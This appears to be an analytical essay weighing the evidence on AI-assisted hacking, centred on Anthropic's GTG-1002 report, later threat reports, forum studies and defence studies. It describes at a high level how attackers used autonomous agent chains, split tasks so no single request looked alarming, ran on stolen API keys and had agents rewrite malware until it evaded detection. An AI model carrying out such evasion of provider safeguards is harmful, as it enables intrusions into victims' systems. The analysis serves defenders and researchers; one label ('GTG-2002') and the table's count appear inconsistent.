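The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) gave a second-hand account of the campaign in its letter to Amodei. Eleven of the letter's twelve footnotes cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a Wall Street Journal article that drew on interviews with Anthropic. The letter cites no government intelligence. The invitation to Amodei shows that Congress was worried but adds no evidence about the attack, although *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) treats it as a sign of how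 serious the episode was.

### Confirmation or repetition?

Several respected publications now describe the campaign, which can make it seem better confirmed than it is. In 2026, for example, MITRE gave the campaign its own ATT&CK entry, C0062, with a separate citation for each technique. All of those citations lead to Anthropic's full report. The entry's only other source, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, is Anthropic's web summary.

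The same update added an entry on Russian attacks on Polish energy infrastructure in December 2025. That entry has four references, including ones from Poland's national computer emergency team and the security company ESET, and it records a disagreement about which Russian agency was responsible. C0062 rests on a single report, as some other entries do, and is not a second investigation.

The entry supplies the mapping to ATT&CK that djnn had found missing, which makes the case more useful to defenders. It is also more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, describing the group as having a "likely China nexus". But it goes further than Anthropic in one place, where it lists the operators' servers under a technique for taking over other people's machines. Anthropic wrote only that the operators used dedicated systems for penetration testing. A later study in which Anthropic mapped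 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK also relies on the company's own summaries.

Academic papers have also repeated Anthropic's account. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, calls the campaign "a qualitative change" and repeats the high-confidence attribution to China. It cites Anthropic and a client memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, whose title describes Anthropic disrupting the "first documented case" of such an attack.

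The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says in its chapter on cyberattacks that "one AI developer reported" the automated intrusion, and cites a single reference. The key points at the start of the chapter omit that qualification and say that at least one real-world incident has involved semi-autonomous capabilities, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. That closely matches Anthropic's description of GTG-1002, and the chapter offers no separate evidence for the claim.

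## What does the case show about the misuse of AI for hacking?

Anthropic argued that less experienced and less well-funded groups can now mount attacks like the GTG-1002 campaign, that other leading AI models can be misused in the same way, and that defenders need the same AI abilities the attackers used. Evidence from 2026 strongly supports the claim about other models. AI has also made capable hackers more productive, but there is much less evidence that it turns novices into capable ones. AI has helped some large companies find and fix flaws in their software, though nobody has yet shown that fewer attacks succeed as a result.

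The GTG-1002 case is poor evidence about what unskilled attackers can do with AI. Anthropic believes the group was state-sponsored, and its engineers did a lot of skilled work to build the attack framework. The case shows what such a group can do with fewer people. Evidence about whether weaker groups can do the same has to come from other attacks.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's broadest evidence comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published in June. The paper analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The team chose accounts whose activity it knew in enough detail to match to MITRE ATT&CK, so the sample is neither complete nor random. From a summary of each account's activity, the team recorded 13,873 uses of ATT&CK techniques, or about 17 per account.

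The team then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three things: how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the user did or could have done. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still stand out. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

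The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to about 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues report that more people with low or middling skills had begun to use Claude during live operations as well as to prepare for them. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). Both findings fit the claim that the barriers to hacking have fallen.

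But most of these users' activity was much more limited than GTG-1002's. About two thirds of them (560) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The rise in risk is also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it. The second six months began around September 2025, just after Anthropic had started building a classifier for intrusions like GTG-2002's, and a company that looks harder for live intrusions will find more of them. Anthropic also designed the score and applied it to its own summaries. Even if the scores are right, the 56 per cent figure covers only people whom Anthropic caught and knew a lot about. The sample leaves out anyone who escaped notice, and probably many amateurs who gave up or lost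 their accounts before doing much.

### Why GTG-1002 scored 100

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, and Guru and colleagues call it the highest-risk actor they had seen. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number and several low-risk ones used more. The number of techniques isn't one of the three parts of the risk score, and was only weakly related to the score.

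Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to how GTG-1002 connected its techniques. Suppose one person asks Claude for help scanning a network, stealing a password and copying a database, and carries out each step himself. Another person sets up an agent that does all three in a row and uses each result to choose the next step. Both use the same three techniques, but the second person can attack many more targets in a day. ATT&CK had no identifier for this autonomous chaining, so counting techniques doesn't capture it.

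This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Guru and colleagues also say that GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. A suspected state group that did that would presumably have scored very high for threat and damage even if people had typed every command. The score of 100 therefore doesn't measure how autonomous the operation was.

### Spies, students and a lone hacktivist

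In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state agencies to individuals. One reason is that attackers no longer have to build a framework from scratch, because free ones now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 built. Several of the operations in the report used these free frameworks. If the framework was the hardest part of GTG-1002's system to build, their availability removes the biggest obstacle to copying it.

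Three of the cases show how different these attackers are:

| Group | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Organisations targeted | Successes described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | about 30 | about 4 break-ins |
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked spies | more than 20 | email taken from at least 8 |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | about 50 | at least 3 break-ins or data thefts |
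| GTG-50029 | one French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | access to at least 14 |

GTG-20006 spied mainly on Ukrainian and European governments and on companies that make military drones. Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. A person still chose each target. The case is worrying for defenders, who have long relied on forcing attackers to rebuild their tools. It has little bearing on whether AI lets less skilled people carry out such attacks, because these attackers were already experts.

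GTG-10007 looks more like a test of that claim, since two of its members were undergraduates in Hunan province. But they weren't beginners. They were studying computing and communications, and one had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. Like GTG-1002, the group used a lead agent to assign tasks to others and kept records between sessions. GTG-1002 mostly worked office hours, but some of GTG-10007's agents kept collecting information and looking for software flaws while their owners were away. In one month they produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

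The best evidence that AI has lowered the barriers to hacking is the case of GTG-50029, a hacktivist (a hacker with a political motive) who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Working alone, the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. That is a higher success rate than GTG-1002's, although a small party's website is usually easier to break into than a large technology company. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search site to expose members of the movement they opposed. A year or two earlier, this would probably have taken a team. But Anthropic does not establish how well the hacktivist could already program, so the case is stronger evidence that one person can now do a team's work than that the person can be unskilled.

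Anthropic says none of the operations in the report depended on an entirely novel technique. Anthropic seems to mean broad methods, because the hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw that Claude had helped turn into a working attack.

The later report also warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones Anthropic has found. They show that several kinds of attacker now work this way, but not how common it is among any of them. Press coverage such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* relies on Anthropic's account of the cases. Outsiders can check more than they could for GTG-1002, because this time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several groups. The report also notes that Microsoft had described one of GTG-20006's methods in July.

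### What people outside Anthropic have seen

Researchers who study cybercriminals have found much less change. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a large archive of underground forums for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely.

The researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had helped beginners become hackers. Forum users who could already program said chatbots saved them time, mostly on ordinary coding. Beginners got little out of them because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong or how to fix it. The researchers saw no credible accounts of people using AI to find new vulnerabilities, and almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal services. AI had made more difference to spam websites,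 social media bots and romance scams.

Hughes and colleagues point out that lack of technical skill was never much of a barrier to ordinary cybercrime, since beginners can buy or download ready-made tools. An AI that writes tools for them may therefore add little.

The study was published in March 2026, and the researchers later added forum posts up to July. By then, many forum users had adopted Claude for coding, but beginners still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful out of it.

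This evidence is limited because it comes from forums anyone can join. State hackers don't discuss their work there, and a criminal with a profitable new method has good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that somebody would normally have started selling tools or guides based on such a method, and they found no serious market for them. This is a fair argument about ordinary criminals, but it doesn't cover someone like the lone hacktivist, who wasn't selling anything.

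The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled because they cover different groups. Anthropic looked for the most notable abusers of its product, while the Cambridge-led team looked at a broad population that included many beginners. AI could be making a small number of competent people far more dangerous while doing little for everyone else.

AI misuse may also have changed since the forum data ended. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used agent frameworks security professionals originally designed to test their own defences. Anthropic, drawing on different sources, also found attackers using one of the frameworks the NCSC listed.

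The NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new, and said that the frameworks gave a typical attacker "no new capability". But the frameworks did make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. For now, the frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect. Martin gives no figures for the rise, so its size is unknown.

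Only three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that companies were finding far more software flaws but that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. These statements are compatible if attackers are mainly using AI to find old mistakes, such as exposed passwords and unpatched machines, and have not yet made much use of the newly discovered flaws.

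### Other models

Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, so its reports make Claude look central. The NCSC gives a more useful account here, attributing the low cost of recent attacks largely to the availability of frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The open models are open-weight, so anybody can download them and run them on their own computers. The resellers offer unauthorised access to commercial models.

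*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which two leading Chinese open-weight models performed on hacking tasks about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. The newer of the two, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026, which would put it level with American models from roughly November 2025 to February 2026. GTG-1002 was active in September 2025, so an attacker with enough computing power can probably now download and run a model that is at least as good at hacking as the Claude that GTG-1002 used.

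The best commercial models are still well ahead. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models write exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Models may also differ in how readily they help attackers. Some forum users in the study by Hughes and colleagues said the Chinese model DeepSeek had looser restrictions than American ones, but this evidence is anecdotal.

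### Does AI help defenders as much?

Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 data, but a company's use of its own product is weak evidence for this claim.

Project Glasswing provided a better one. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. They were to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Mosk compared 13 participants, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Anthropic itself, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic bars from using its models. The study covered the six months on either side of the launch and measured how much faster the number of publicly disclosed flaws grew at the firms with access.

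Disclosures at those firms rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150 per cent. The firms still fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so the extra work did not seem to overwhelm them. They may not keep up that pace, because Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them.

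The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The Chinese firms are mostly smaller and follow different disclosure rules. When Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms for comparison instead, the estimated rise was only about 40 per cent. But that comparison had to end in May 2026 because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The effect seems to have grown over time, so ending early may have lowered the estimate.

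It is also unclear whether attackers were worse off. The number of exploited flaws did not change measurably when Mosk compared the participants with the other large firms. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month did fall by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting point of 1.4 per cent, but that share can fall just because companies disclose more flaws. If attackers exploit 14 flaws out of 1,000, and the companies then disclose another 1,200 that nobody attacks, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.6 per cent even though the number of exploited flaws is still 14.

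The benefit may take longer to appear. Attackers had probably prepared many of their 2026 attacks before the project began, and exploitation is rare enough that Mosk could have missed a moderate fall in it. Fixing a flaw before anyone attacks it is still useful if users install the update, but the study could not measure whether they did.

Glasswing also tested only one kind of defence. GTG-1002 used stolen credentials to move through networks, and repairing a web browser doesn't stop someone who has a working password. The NCSC says ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.

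The NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Attackers can tolerate mistakes more easily because they lose little if an agent fails a hundred times. A defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent.

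Anthropic is therefore right that defenders can benefit from these abilities, but that doesn't mean everyone should have them. The Glasswing firms benefited while Anthropic withheld the model from the public, which, if anything, supports giving defenders a head start.

### What a model provider can and cannot stop

A provider that runs its own model can watch for misuse, refuse harmful requests, ban accounts and warn victims. Since the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic has added safeguards to its most capable models. These safeguards block some requests as they arrive, such as requests to develop ransomware. Anthropic uses a verification programme for some riskier work that defenders also need to do.

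Such measures seem to have some effect. In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, though the company can report only what it detects. Hughes and colleagues provide more independent evidence that, from late 2024, forum users complained that ways around mainstream chatbots' safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within about a week. The researchers concluded that even imperfect safeguards make large-scale misuse harder.

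Stolen accounts are a harder problem. Programs connect to a commercial model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed its requests with those of the rightful owners. Cancelling a key interrupts an innocent customer's work, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key. Banning users from certain countries or checking their identity does little to stop an attacker who is using somebody else's account.

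Attackers can also split up their work, as GTG-1002 did, so that no single request or account looks alarming. A provider can try to link the requests and accounts, but it needs some sign that they belong to the same operation, and many of the requests will look like legitimate penetration testing. If an attacker divides the work among several companies' models, each company may see only a fragment that looks harmless. Sharing indicators of an attack helps only after one of the companies has noticed something.

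Even if a ban cuts off the attacker's access to the AI, it comes too late for some victims, because the attacker still has the passwords and backdoor accounts that the AI already obtained. The victims have to find and disable those themselves.

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its provider can't monitor their requests or ban them. Safeguards on the best commercial models can still keep those models' abilities from many attackers until open-weight models catch up, which the UK institute estimates will take four to seven months. How much that delay helps depends on how many organisations use it to fix the old weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting.
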